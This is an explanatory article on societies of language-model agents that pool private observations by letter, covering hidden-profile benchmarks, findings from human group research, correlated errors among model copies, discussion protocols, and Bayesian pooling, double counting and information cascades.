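# Societies of language-model agents that pool private observations by letter: building them, and judging what they come to believe

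## What these societies are, and what is known from human groups

A society of language-model agents is a group of AI programs that write to one another over several rounds to reach one conclusion from evidence that no single member holds in full. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) gives a typical case. A complex system has failed. One agent reads the network logs, another monitors the hardware sensors, and a third tracks software errors. Each agent's evidence points to a different cause, and the right diagnosis requires all three sets of evidence.

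Engineers have already built systems close to this one. *Graph of States* (2026) describes a Linux agent, a network agent and a database agent that investigate failures in distributed computer systems. In one investigation, the Linux agent found that the machine's root file system had switched to read-only and that the kernel logs contained reports of corrupted metadata. An agent that looks only at network traffic would find neither fact. A central agent directs the specialists in that system, but where there is no central agent, the specialists must inform each other.

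### What an agent knows, and what a letter adds

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with its own instructions, memory and inbox. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so an agent remembers only what the surrounding program puts into its context, the text the model receives with each call: its instructions, its past observations, the letters that have arrived, and perhaps some notes of its own. Designers often keep these contexts separate on purpose. In *Agentic4PDM* (2026), a system for diagnosing faults in industrial machines, each agent starts with a fresh context that holds only its own inputs and the outputs of earlier agents. This prevents the reasoning on one task from contaminating the next, and it keeps contexts short, which lowers the cost of running the model. However, if an agent leaves an observation out of its output, that observation is lost to all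 the other agents, even when they are copies of the same model.

A private observation is evidence that only one agent has, while shared information is evidence that every agent has from the start. A small task in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) shows how much the difference can matter. A machine is either faulty or sound, with equal probability. In one version of the task, three agents all see the result of a shared inspection that is right 75% of the time, and each also has a private instrument that is right 70% of the time. Suppose the inspection comes out "sound" and all three instruments read "faulty". An agent that knows only the inspection and its own instrument multiplies even odds by 7/3 for the instrument and 1/3 for the inspection. This gives odds of 7 to 9, or a 44% chance of a fault. All three agents therefore lean towards "sound" and would vote for it unanimously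 if they didn't write to each other first. With all three private readings, the odds become (7/3)³ × 1/3, or about 4.2 to 1, and the chance of a fault is 81%. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, a case in which the shared information favours the wrong answer and only the pooled private observations reveal the right one.

A letter is a written message that its sender composes in full before delivery; most papers say "message" or "statement". In a live conversation, a listener can interrupt to ask what a word meant or to say she already knows this. The writer of a letter has to guess what the reader doesn't know, and a question about the letter takes another round. On a shared notice board, which engineers call a blackboard, everybody reads and adds to the same text, so nobody has to choose an addressee. With letters, the members can end up knowing different things, and one claim can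 reach the same reader by two routes and look like two pieces of evidence.

There is little direct evidence on which of these arrangements works best. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) compares free-text debate with structured communication over a blackboard. With free-text debate, the most efficient group size was one agent, whether the members' errors were strongly or weakly correlated. The blackboard supported larger groups, but only when the correlation was low. This isn't clear evidence against letters, because the comparison changes both where the agents write and how structured their writing is, and letters can also be structured.

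### Three findings from human groups

Long before there were agents to test, psychologists had studied why groups of people fail to use what their members know.

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, and his two rivals had four each. When every student read the complete profiles, 83% of 18 groups chose A. In another 38 groups, each student read only two of A's good points but all four of his bad ones. Together the four students still held the complete profile, and they knew their descriptions might differ. Only seven of these groups (18%) chose A, and each had at least two members who preferred A before anyone spoke. In the groups whose descriptions favoured candidate B, individual support for B rose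 from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it.

Part of their explanation is that a fact four people know has four chances of being mentioned. If each person has, say, a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four comes up 76% of the time and a private one 30%. People also tend to recall and mention what supports the candidate they already prefer. Later experiments support the finding. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu and colleagues found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when all members had all the information.

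Solomon Asch studied conformity, which means switching to an answer because the majority gives it. His *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) describes experiments in which a student had to say which of three lines matched a fourth in length, after hearing several others answer. The others were accomplices, and on 12 of 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer. People who judge such lines alone err less than 1% of the time. Asch's 123 subjects went along with the majority in 36.8% of their answers, although about a quarter of them never did. One opponent had almost no effect, three had nearly the full effect, and adding more made little difference. Unanimity mattered a great deal, since subjects with a single truthful partner erred only a quarter as often. The rate may be specific to that time and place, since Perrin and Spencer found almost no conformity when they repeated the study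 in Britain in 1980, according to *Asch Conformity Experiment* on the teaching site Simply Psychology.

Asch's subjects could see the lines for themselves, and the majority had no additional evidence. In a society where agents make private observations, the others may well know something that an agent doesn't, and the agent may be right to move towards their answer. A change of mind therefore doesn't prove conformity. To tell whether the agent conformed, one has to know what evidence came with the majority's answer.

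The psychologist Irving Janis introduced the theory of groupthink in 1971. In *Groupthink*, he uses the word for a state in which the members of a close-knit group seek agreement so strongly that they stop appraising the alternatives realistically. He drew on American foreign-policy failures, including the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961. Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, had set out strong objections to that invasion in a memorandum to the president, but he kept silent at the meetings, and the others could take his silence for consent.

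The evidence for the theory of groupthink is limited. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, points out that Janis relied on case studies and that few researchers have tested his model as a whole. Won-Woo Park did so in 2000, examining 23 of its predictions. Two were supported, and seven of the relationships were significantly in the opposite direction. Aldag also finds no support for the claim that close-knit groups are the most prone to groupthink. For a society of agents, the word is still useful in a narrower sense, to mean agreement that is firmer than the group's pooled evidence warrants and that persists because members defer to one another. This definition doesn't require a theory of cohesion or stress, and such agreement can be measured, at least in tasks where the experimenter knows all the evidence.

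How much of this applies to language models is an open question, and Li and colleagues have turned the hidden profile into a benchmark, HiddenBench, to find out. The counting argument should hold for any writer that passes on only part of what it knows. The social causes are less certain to apply. Some of Asch's subjects feared that their disagreement exposed a defect in themselves, and Janis's officials valued the harmony of their circle. An agent could reproduce such behaviour from the human text in its training data, or defer to others for a different reason.

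### Why copies of one model are not a crowd

In many societies all the members are copies of one model, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The nearest human parallel is one person answering the same question several times. As *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) notes, earlier work on human estimates found that averaging one person's repeated guesses helps less than averaging different people's guesses.

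A standard formula puts a number on the loss. If N agents make errors with an average pairwise correlation ρ, they are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With ρ at zero, ten agents count as ten; with ρ at one, they count as one. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured a correlation of 0.70 among copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, on questions about common misconceptions. Ten copies were then worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and forty were worth hardly more. When the ten traded in a simulated prediction market, the market was right 67.6% of the time against 70.2% for one copy alone, a difference within the margin of error. Mixing models from different developers lowered the correlation to 0.40, which makes ten agents worth about 2.2.

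Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a late stage of training that pushes a model towards answers that people or a reward model rate highly. In one 8-billion-parameter model, that stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. The study's questions may exaggerate the effect, because models trained on similar text will share misconceptions.

Better models do not solve this problem. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) had language models infer teammates' hidden traits from their behaviour, and measured how often three observers running the same model all misread the same teammate. The error rate was 32% for GPT-5.4-mini and 11% for the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5. The chance that all three observers were wrong fell only from 16% to 9%, whereas with independent errors it would have fallen from 3.4% to 0.15%. When one copy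 of the stronger model was wrong, the other two usually were too.

Mixing different models in a group does not fully prevent shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard. When two models both erred, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Pairs of more accurate models agreed in their errors more often, even when the models came from different companies. These models are now old, but Beaumaster and Schrater's result gives no reason to think the pattern has faded.

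In the studies by Begin and by Kim, every model answered the same questions from the same text. The three agents in the opening case are better placed, because a network log and a temperature sensor can fail independently even when identical models read them. But the copies still read in the same way. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) mathematically separates failures in the sources from errors that all copies make in extracting facts from them. These shared errors limit what the group can learn, and neither more agents nor more varied prompts can raise that limit. So a fourth agent can add a good deal if it reads a new sensor, but may add almost nothing if it rereads the network log.

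### From a simulated town to debate

The first well-known society of language-model agents was built to produce believable behaviour rather than to find the truth. In 2023 Park and colleagues put 25 agents into a small simulated town, where they kept memories, made plans and talked when they met. News spread among them, including an invitation to a Valentine's Day party. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour* (2024), James He, Steve Rathje and colleagues analysed a simulated online society of 33,299 chatbots. They found that communities formed around a common language and, among the chatbots that mostly used English, around similar posts. They recommend such simulations as a tool for social science, and James He works for a company called Artificial Societies. If agents that write alike also gather together, their letters will tend to go to the readers who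 need them least, but the study did not test whether the chatbots' beliefs became more accurate.

Du and colleagues proposed multi-agent debate in 2023 to make models' answers more accurate. Several copies of a model answer the same question, read each other's answers, and revise their own over a few rounds. The exchange was meant to correct errors. For example, a copy that had made an arithmetic mistake would notice it after reading a correct solution. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* summarizes later research as showing that the gains depend on the protocol and come mostly from the vote over the agents' answers, with little due to the exchange itself. These debaters all start from the same question and hold no private observations, so they can correct each other's mistakes but have no new evidence to share.

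Agents with private observations can gain something from writing to one another that a vote cannot supply. The practical question is when their letters bring the group closer to the truth. Two scores provide a comparison. The silent baseline is the score the same society achieves when its members cannot write, and the full-information baseline is the score a single agent achieves with all the evidence. For the machine with three instruments, each agent begins at a 44% chance of a fault, while the whole evidence supports 81%. Three letters that each report "my instrument reads faulty" are enough to bring the agents to 81%. If all three instead write "probably sound", which accurately states what each believes, they all become more confident that the machine is sound and move further from the truth.

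## Building a task that only pooled observations can solve

Testing whether letters help requires a task with a known answer that no member of the society can reach alone. Li and colleagues presented HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks, known as hidden profiles, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. In each task, three or four agents, each with one private fact, discuss a case and then choose from a short list of answers.

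### The evacuation of a village

In one task from an earlier version of *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025), for example, four agents play the leaders of a village that has to evacuate before a disaster. All four know the same nine facts. A bridge over the river leads to West City, a tunnel leads to East Town, and a driveway and some walking trails lead up North Hill. Most villagers can leave by car, but children and the elderly may need help if they have to walk. West City has hotels with supplies, and East Town offers shelter and volunteers. The school on North Hill is usable but lacks privacy, and a mudslide has blocked the driveway.

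On these facts North Hill looks like the worst choice. Each leader also has one private fact:

- The river is just below the level of the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- The supply truck has reported a fire that blocks all traffic.

The first two facts rule out West City only when combined. Cars can still cross a bridge when the river is just below it, and a release of water matters little if the river is low. The two facts about the truck must also be combined, because a leader who has heard of the fire but doesn't know where the truck was going can't tell which road is closed. With all four facts, the leaders can see that the bridge is about to flood and the tunnel is impassable, so the villagers must walk up North Hill. If any one of the four isn't shared, at least one road to a better-equipped town still seems open.

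Li and colleagues wrote two more versions of the story, one in which West City is the right choice and one in which East Town is. An agent that always heads for high ground would be right in only one of the three versions, so the extra versions guard against one way of being right for the wrong reason. They also assigned the private facts to the agents at random and shuffled the order of the facts separately for each agent.

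The agents take turns in the discussion. In the first round, each agent reads what the earlier speakers have written, and in later rounds it answers the latest message from every other agent. The standard discussion runs for 15 rounds, and agents are instructed to write only one or two sentences at a time.

### Scores before and after the discussion

Each agent votes twice, once before the discussion and once after it. Under the average rule, the group's score is the proportion of its members who chose the right answer:

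Y = (number of agents who chose correctly) / N

Under the majority rule, the score is 1 if more than half of the members chose correctly and 0 otherwise, so a group of four needs three correct votes. HiddenBench uses the average rule by default. The two rules can give very different scores. When Li and colleagues told agents to be very confrontational, 25.8% of the individual votes were right, but no group had a correct majority.

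The vote before the discussion, Y_pre, serves as the silent baseline, and Y_full stands for the full-information baseline. The score after the discussion, Y_post, normally falls somewhere between them. A convenient summary is the share of the distance that the discussion covers:

(Y_post − Y_pre) / (Y_full − Y_pre)

Li and colleagues credit a model with strong collective reasoning if this share exceeds 0.4 and its full-information baseline exceeds 0.8.

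In the 2025 version, agents running GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model of that year, improved from 0.433 to 0.689 through discussion even when all of them had every fact from the start. They had no new evidence to share, so the improvement must have come from further reasoning or from correcting mistakes. Part of the gain in a hidden profile may come from the same source. A stricter silent baseline would let each isolated agent reconsider its answer as often as the agents in the discussion do. The full-information baseline is also not an upper limit on a group's performance, because a group that pools all its facts and then discusses them can do better than one agent that reads them once.

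Chance is another useful reference, and a study of the party game Mafia, which a later section describes, builds it into its scale. In a hidden profile, the silent baseline should lie well below chance because each agent's evidence is misleading. A group could therefore raise its score by ignoring its evidence and guessing at random.

### Writing and filtering the tasks

A language model wrote most of the 65 tasks from a detailed recipe. It first chooses the number of participants, at least three possible answers, the correct answer, and a decoy. It then writes shared facts that make the decoy look best, followed by one private fact for each participant. The recipe ends with three checks:

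1. A participant who knows the shared facts and one private fact should still prefer the decoy.
2. With all the facts on the table, only the correct answer should remain possible.
3. Without any one of the private facts, the correct answer should no longer be certain.

The recipe recommends making a table with facts as rows and answers as columns, and marking the answers that are consistent with each fact. This is good advice for anyone writing such a task by hand.

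A task that satisfies its author on all three points can still fail in practice, so Li and colleagues also tested the candidates on agents. They rejected a task if agents with all the facts were right less than about 80% of the time, because it was too hard or had no clear solution. They also rejected it if agents with only their own facts were right more than about 20% of the time, because the private facts were not hidden well enough. Fifty-seven of the 200 candidates passed. The other eight tasks are hand-written scenarios and adaptations of earlier studies with people.

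These thresholds are much stricter than the paper's formal definition of a hidden profile, which requires only that at least one agent be wrong before the discussion and that the full evidence lead to the right answer. A task would meet this definition even if three of the four agents knew the answer at the start.

A builder should measure both baselines again for every new model. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) reports HiddenBench scores for 12 other models, including two DeepSeek-v4 models from 2026. The silent baseline was between 0.046 and 0.159 for all of them, so the shared facts mislead a wide range of models. But the full-information baseline ranged from 0.267 to 0.954. If a very small model scores only 0.267 when it has all the facts, a low group score is almost no evidence of how well its copies communicate.

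### How the groups scored

Across the 15 models that Li and colleagues tested, groups averaged 30.1% after discussion, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. The generated tasks offer at least three answers, so blind guessing would score at most a third. Groups had generally scored much lower before discussion, so discussion helped them, but only to about the level of guessing.

The same was true of GPT-4.1 on the three evacuation tasks, which Li and colleagues also gave to 24 groups of four people recruited online. The table shows these results, followed by Babu and colleagues' results for five models on the whole benchmark. The last column shows what share of the gap between the two baselines the discussion closed.

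| Group members | Tasks | Before discussion | After discussion | All facts, no discussion | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Evacuation | 0.008 | 0.233 | 0.733 | 31% |
| People | Evacuation | 0.125 | 0.385 | 0.604 | 54% |
| Phi-4 | HiddenBench | 0.077 | 0.195 | 0.877 | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | HiddenBench | 0.108 | 0.282 | 0.826 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | HiddenBench | 0.077 | 0.431 | 0.954 | 40% |
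| Mistral-24B | HiddenBench | 0.072 | 0.467 | 0.908 | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HiddenBench | 0.077 | 0.354 | 0.610 | 52% |

People did worse than GPT-4.1 when they had all the facts, but they gained more from discussion. There were few human groups, however, and the evacuation tasks are hard even with complete evidence. Neither GPT-4.1 nor the human participants reached the 80% that Li and colleagues required of their generated tasks. Some of the failures therefore probably came from drawing the wrong conclusion, which better communication would not fix.

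Among the 15 models, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Pro stood out, but neither a model's size nor its score with all the facts reliably predicted how well its groups would do. In the table, Phi-4 and Mistral-24B score almost equally well with all the facts, yet the Mistral groups scored more than twice as high after discussion. Llama-3.1-8B beat Qwen3-32B in groups although it was far weaker alone. Most of these models are old by now. The exception, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, had the best score of the 12 models with all the facts, but its groups covered only 40% of the distance when they discussed the case in a fixed order.

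### Rounds, prompts and group size

Li and colleagues then varied the set-up, using GPT-4.1 and mostly the same three tasks. Group scores rose from 0.108 after five rounds to 0.200 after ten and 0.233 after fifteen, then fell to 0.133 after twenty. They interpret the fall as a sign that long discussions reinforce a wrong consensus. They may be right, but the standard errors are large (0.069 at fifteen rounds and 0.033 at twenty), and the difference could be due to chance.

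The tone of the instructions made little difference as long as it was friendly. Three cooperative or constructive prompts gave scores between 0.200 and 0.242, and a prompt to reason step by step gave 0.222.

A single agent with instructions to dissent had a much larger effect. Groups with one such agent scored 0.492, about double the usual 0.233, while groups with two scored 0.342 and groups with three only 0.242. Some of the improvement with one dissenter was present before any discussion. The silent baseline, which is the score before anyone has written, was 0.100 instead of 0.008. With four dissenters it was 0.342, and discussion raised it only to 0.375. In a hidden profile the obvious answer is always wrong, so an agent that rejects obvious answers will do better without having learned anything. Much of the improvement with one dissenter still seems to come from the discussion, since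 the gain over the silent baseline is 0.392, compared with 0.225 for an ordinary group. In a task where the obvious answer is usually right, the same dissenter might do harm.

Larger groups generally gained less from discussion. It added 0.348 to the score of groups of three, 0.250 for groups of four, 0.064 for groups of five, 0.197 for groups of six, and 0.006 for groups of seven. The decline isn't steady, and the figures for groups of five, six and seven each come from only five tasks, which differ between sizes. Some decline would be expected even if agents in larger groups were just as forthcoming, because each additional member holds another fact the group needs. If each private fact has an 80% chance of coming up, independently of the others, all of them come up 51% of the time in a group of three (0.8³) and 21% of the time in a group of seven (0.8⁷).

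### Why the private facts stay unsaid

A group can fail because nobody mentions a private fact, or because nobody draws the right conclusion after hearing it. Li and colleagues ran two experiments to find out which was happening. In the first, called Reveal-All, every agent had to disclose all its information in the first round. The group score rose from 0.233 to 0.967. This is higher than the 0.733 that single agents scored with all the facts, which fits the earlier finding that discussion helps even agents that have nothing left to disclose.

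In the second experiment, an extra agent acted as secretary and, in each round, summarised what the others had disclosed. This should have helped if the groups had been failing because members forgot earlier messages, but the score fell to 0.100. A summary can't contain a fact that nobody has mentioned, and it may well make the shared facts more prominent by repeating them.

The paper concludes from this that agents can use facts once they have been told them, but don't consider what others might know and have not yet said. It supports the second claim with passages from the discussions. Agents running Gemini-2.5-Pro noticed differences in what they knew, with remarks such as "Your point about the dam is new to me", and then asked for missing facts. Weaker models settled early, as in "I agree—let's choose East Town".

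The first part of this diagnosis is well supported, at least for GPT-4.1. The second is more speculative, because Reveal-All shows that the missing facts were the problem but not why the agents left them out. The set-up gives them several reasons. An agent has a list of around ten facts and can't tell which one is private. It has to choose what to fit into one or two sentences at a time, although 15 rounds would give it room for the whole list. In the scenario text that Li and colleagues print for the West City version, agents are also promised a bonus if everyone chooses correctly and told that coordination is critical, which could encourage them to agree quickly.

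### When agents know that their information differs

The most obvious objection to HiddenBench is that nobody tells the agents that they have different information. An agent that assumes everyone has read the same facts has little reason to repeat them or to ask about others. Li and colleagues deliberately withheld this to prevent agents from asking for the missing pieces, and to imitate real situations in which people don't realise that their knowledge differs. The human participants weren't told either, so the comparison with people is fair in this respect.

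Telling GPT-4.1 agents about the asymmetry raised their score from 0.233 to 0.367, and asking them to share all their information raised it to 0.467. The first prompt closed about a quarter of the 0.5 gap between an ordinary discussion and the full-information baseline, and the second closed almost half. In both cases the average and majority scores were identical, which suggests that group members nearly always ended up agreeing, whether right or wrong.

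So the objection is partly correct. The 30.1% figure describes groups whose members weren't told that they held different information, and a society whose agents have been told this should do better. But not knowing it explains only part of the problem. The students in Stasser and Titus's experiment knew that their descriptions might differ, and most of their groups still chose the wrong candidate.

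The difference between 0.467 and 0.967 is the more useful result for someone building a society. Both conditions aim at full disclosure. In the first, agents are asked to disclose but choose what to write in each message, whereas in the second, disclosure is a fixed step before any discussion. Building disclosure into the procedure is safer than relying on an instruction.

There is also no reason to withhold the briefing outside an experiment. The hidden-profile prompt in *CollabSim* (2026), a method for studying how agents collaborate, tells each participant that it has only some of the information and that others may know things it does not. The prompt that *BASIS* (2026) uses for the HiddenBench tasks goes further. It asks an agent to consider, before replying, what evidence each of the others might have or lack and why they might be recommending a particular answer. It also asks the agent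 to keep reported observations separate from interpretations. The control groups have the same facts, schedule and number of agents, so this design directly tests whether thinking about other agents' knowledge is the missing skill.

### Giving the discussion a structure

Li and colleagues' remedy is a protocol named Exchange-then-Decide, in which each agent has to bring up new facts and challenge the answer that the group currently favours. They report that it substantially improved results across model families and closed much of the gap to single agents with all the facts. They tested it on 18 tasks on which ordinary discussion had scored only 0.037, so there was far more room for improvement than on the benchmark as a whole. The protocol also combines disclosure with challenge, and disclosure may account for most of the improvement, given how well Reveal-All did without any instruction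 to challenge.

Babu and colleagues offer some evidence on this point. In their system, agents report how probable they consider each answer after every message, and a controller monitors the discussion for signs such as disagreement, repetition, or high confidence with little new evidence. The controller then requests one of four things: a challenge to the leading answer, an explanation of a disagreement, a fact that nobody has mentioned, or a contribution from an agent that has written little. When the researchers removed each request in turn, accuracy fell most without the one to quiet agents. Removing the request for new facts also lowered accuracy considerably, while removing the challenge had only a modest effect.

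Averaged over the 12 models, a controller with simple fixed rules scored 0.83, compared with 0.26 for discussion in a fixed order. On 11 of the models, the best controller equalled or beat the full-information baseline. But the system tries every possible request on the agents before keeping one, which takes far more computation than an ordinary discussion. The two may also have been scored on different tasks, because the system's scores are consistent with a set of 45 tasks and those for ordinary discussion with all 65. The difference is probably too large for this to explain it, but the exact gain is uncertain.

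Simpler arrangements also work. *Proxifield* (Tambwekar, Feng and colleagues, 2026) ran HiddenBench with three sizes of Qwen3.5, a recent family of open models. In one condition, the agents posted their information to a shared blackboard. In another, a program compared what each agent said it needed with what the others knew, and delivered that agent's message to one or two of them. Both conditions beat the original HiddenBench discussion at every model size. With the smallest model, the blackboard scored 0.77 and selective delivery 0.63. With the largest, they were nearly equal, with the blackboard at 0.78 and selective delivery at 0.79 to 0.81. The paper's explanation is that any agent can post a fact to a blackboard, but selective delivery works only if an agent can tell what it is missing and say so clearly.

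In the reasoning tasks of *MASBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that each see part of a situation, agents scored higher with a protocol for requesting clues and sharing evidence than in free discussion, and their typical message was considerably shorter.

Tambwekar and colleagues left one arrangement out of their HiddenBench test, a central agent to which all the others report. That agent would have received every private fact, which defeats the purpose of the benchmark. But for an engineer, that is a good reason to try it first. If all the observations fit into one agent's context and nothing prevents collecting them there, the full-information baseline is itself a working system, and a society that exchanges letters has to beat it to justify using more resources.

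## What correct pooling of evidence would look like

The full-information baseline is an imperfect standard because an agent with all the evidence can still draw the wrong conclusion, as GPT-4.1 sometimes did on the evacuation tasks. When the experimenter knows how reliable each observation is, they can use probability theory to calculate the belief that the evidence supports, which is a stricter standard. A group can miss this standard by being either less sure or more sure than its evidence warrants.

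### Adding up independent signals

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and p is the probability of A. The odds of A are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

Log-odds are zero at 50%, positive when A is more likely and negative when B is. They are useful because independent evidence adds up. A signal that is right with probability q moves the log-odds by ln(q / (1 − q)) towards the answer it supports. "Independent" means that, for a given true answer, an error in one signal doesn't make an error in another more likely.

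Suppose five agents each hold a private signal that is right 70% of the time. Each signal shifts the log-odds by ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. If the odds start even and three signals point to A and two to B, the total is 3 × 0.85 − 2 × 0.85 = 0.85, which corresponds to a probability of 0.70 for A. The two signals for B cancel two of those for A, so the group should be exactly as sure as one agent with one signal. If its members finish their discussion 95% sure of A, they may well be right, but their evidence doesn't justify that confidence.

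More accurate signals should get more weight. A signal that is right 90% of the time has a log-odds weight of 2.20, which is more than two 70% signals together (1.69) but less than three (2.54). *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) extends this to questions with several answers. It proves that, under its model of agents' errors, the best rule is a vote that gives more accurate agents more weight.

Agents often report their beliefs without the signals behind them. If they all started from even odds and their evidence is independent, a reader can combine the beliefs by adding their log-odds, which is the same as multiplying their probabilities and rescaling. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) combines language models' answers with this product, and notes that it is exact only if the agents' private information is independent.

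Shared information breaks that condition. In the earlier example of the machine, each of the three agents put the chance of a fault at 44%, and each had already taken the shared inspection into account. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* compares three ways of combining such forecasts, and for this machine they give very different results:

| Rule | Calculation | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|
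| Average the forecasts | (0.44 + 0.44 + 0.44) / 3 | 44% |
| Add up the log-odds | 3 × (−0.25) = −0.75 | 32% |
| Add up, then remove the repeats | −0.75 − 2 × (−1.10) = 1.44 | 81% |

The inspection is worth −1.10 and is part of all three forecasts, so the plain sum counts it three times. Subtracting it twice gives the correct 81%. To do this, the reader also needs the forecast that follows from the shared information alone.

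If facts are informative only in combination, agents have to send each other the facts themselves, because no rule for combining their forecasts helps. In another task from the same paper, one agent knows an error code and another has a manual that lists a yes-or-no decision for each of 16 or 64 codes, half of them yes and half no. Each agent alone can only report 50%, so pooling their forecasts also gives 50%. The two village leaders with facts about the supply truck had the same problem.

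### Counting one report twice

A reader double counts if one of the three signals for A arrives through two correspondents and the reader takes it for two signals. The count becomes four to two, the log-odds rise to 1.69, and the reader's belief in A goes from 0.70 to 0.84. The same happens with a lone report, which justifies a belief of 0.70 but produces one of 0.84 if the reader hears it from two people and counts it as two reports.

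The error can also grow by itself. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents* (Jain and Krishnamurthy, 2024) describes how an agent contributes an observation to a shared belief, later receives the updated belief, and adds the same observation again. Signal-processing engineers call this "data incest". Suppose there are two agents, and only one has a signal, which gives A a probability of 0.70. In every exchange, each agent adds the other's log-odds to its own as if they were new evidence. After the first exchange, both believe A with probability 0.70. Although they still have only one signal between them, their probability rises to 0.84 after the second exchange, 0.97 after the third, and 0.999 after the fourth.

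Language models do double-count repeated reports. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), models judged false claims about invented people. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, accepted a claim 33% of the time after one report and 96% of the time after three identical copies. Gemini Pro's acceptance rate rose from 11% to 59% with three copies, and to 100% with three differently worded reports. Some increase is reasonable for the reworded reports, because they could have come from separate witnesses. But an agent that relays a report in a letter will usually reword it, so double counting may be harder to notice in letters than in copied text. Adding a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story made no significant difference for Phi-4 or Llama 3.2.

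One remedy is to trace every report to its origin. The system in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does this before letting an agent change its belief, and treats reports with the same origin as depending on the same evidence. A simpler remedy is to tell agents to count each source once.

That instruction can throw away real evidence, because three readings from one sensor may be better than one even though they share its faults. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates the correct weight for a source that issues three reports, each right 65% of the time. If all three agree and their errors are independent, they count as three separate reports and justify a belief of 86%, starting from even odds. At an error correlation of 0.3, they count as 1.70 reports (74%), and at 0.6 they count as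 1.27 (69%). Only exact copies count as a single report (65%).

Shao and his colleagues then gave four models from 2026 a series of such problems, with the reliability and the correlation stated in the prompt. When the errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction to count each source once in all 744 cases, and their answers got worse. The mean squared distance from the correct probability rose by 0.044, almost exactly the loss that the rule itself causes, so their answers without the instruction must have been nearly perfect. GPT-6 Luna followed the rule in only 165 of the 744 cases, but its answers improved slightly. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when errors were independent and better when the reports were copies. A builder should therefore test the instruction on the particular model first. In a real society, nobody can state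 the correlation in the prompt, and these results don't show how well the stronger models would do without that information.

### Following earlier choices

Agents can also lose evidence by sharing only their choices. Suppose agents choose A or B one after another, each with a private signal that is right 70% of the time. Each agent sees its own signal and the earlier choices, but not the others' signals, and follows its own signal if the evidence is tied.

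The first agent follows its signal. The second does too, either because its signal agrees with the first choice or because the evidence is tied. Everyone can work out both signals from these two choices. If both agents chose A, the third starts with log-odds of 1.69 for A. Its own signal can lower this only to 0.85, so it chooses A whatever it has observed. The fourth agent can work this out, so it learns nothing from the third choice and is in the same position as the third agent was. Every later agent is too, so none of them adds any evidence, and this is called a cascade. If the first two choices differ, they cancel out and the third agent starts from even odds, as the first did.

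For each pair that starts from a tie, both signals are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and they disagree the remaining 42% of the time. The probability that the cascade, when it comes, is a wrong one is

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) ≈ 0.16

After ten agents have chosen, there is about a 99% chance that a cascade has begun. Once it has, adding more agents doesn't improve accuracy. A thousand agents will still be wrong about 16% of the time, although their thousand signals, if pooled, would leave almost no doubt. An observer who sees ten agents in a row choose A, and treats those choices as ten independent signals, will put the odds that A is right at nearly 4,800 to 1, when the correct odds are 5.4 to 1.

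Now let five agents vote before they see each other's choices. The majority is right with probability 0.84, so five independent voters do about as well as a cascade of any length. Unlike the cascade, the vote improves with numbers, to 0.92 with eleven voters and 0.97 with 21. (This 0.84 is an average over all possible results. After a vote of three to two, the right belief is still 0.70, and after a unanimous vote it is 0.99.)

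The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, stated the general result in 1785. It requires a question with two answers, voters who are each right with the same probability above one half, and errors that are independent given the true answer. Under these conditions, a majority of an odd number of voters is more accurate than a single voter, and its probability of being right approaches one as the number grows. If each voter is right less than half the time, larger groups are more likely to be wrong.

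Societies of agents often violate both of the last two conditions, because a hidden profile makes most members wrong at the start and copies of one model share their errors. A later section compares voting with discussion in practice.

### Cascades among language models

Economists described information cascades in 1992, and Jain and Krishnamurthy applied the theory to language-model agents in 2024. In their design, the model only extracts a few features from a text, and a separate program updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule and chooses an action. Jain and Krishnamurthy prove that such agents, acting in sequence, enter a cascade after finitely many steps with probability 1. Letting each agent also see the private observations of a limited number of predecessors doesn't prevent this.

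With two possible answers, the cascade starts once the public belief in one of them is stronger than any single signal. If the model reads more accurately, this threshold is higher and the cascade starts later.

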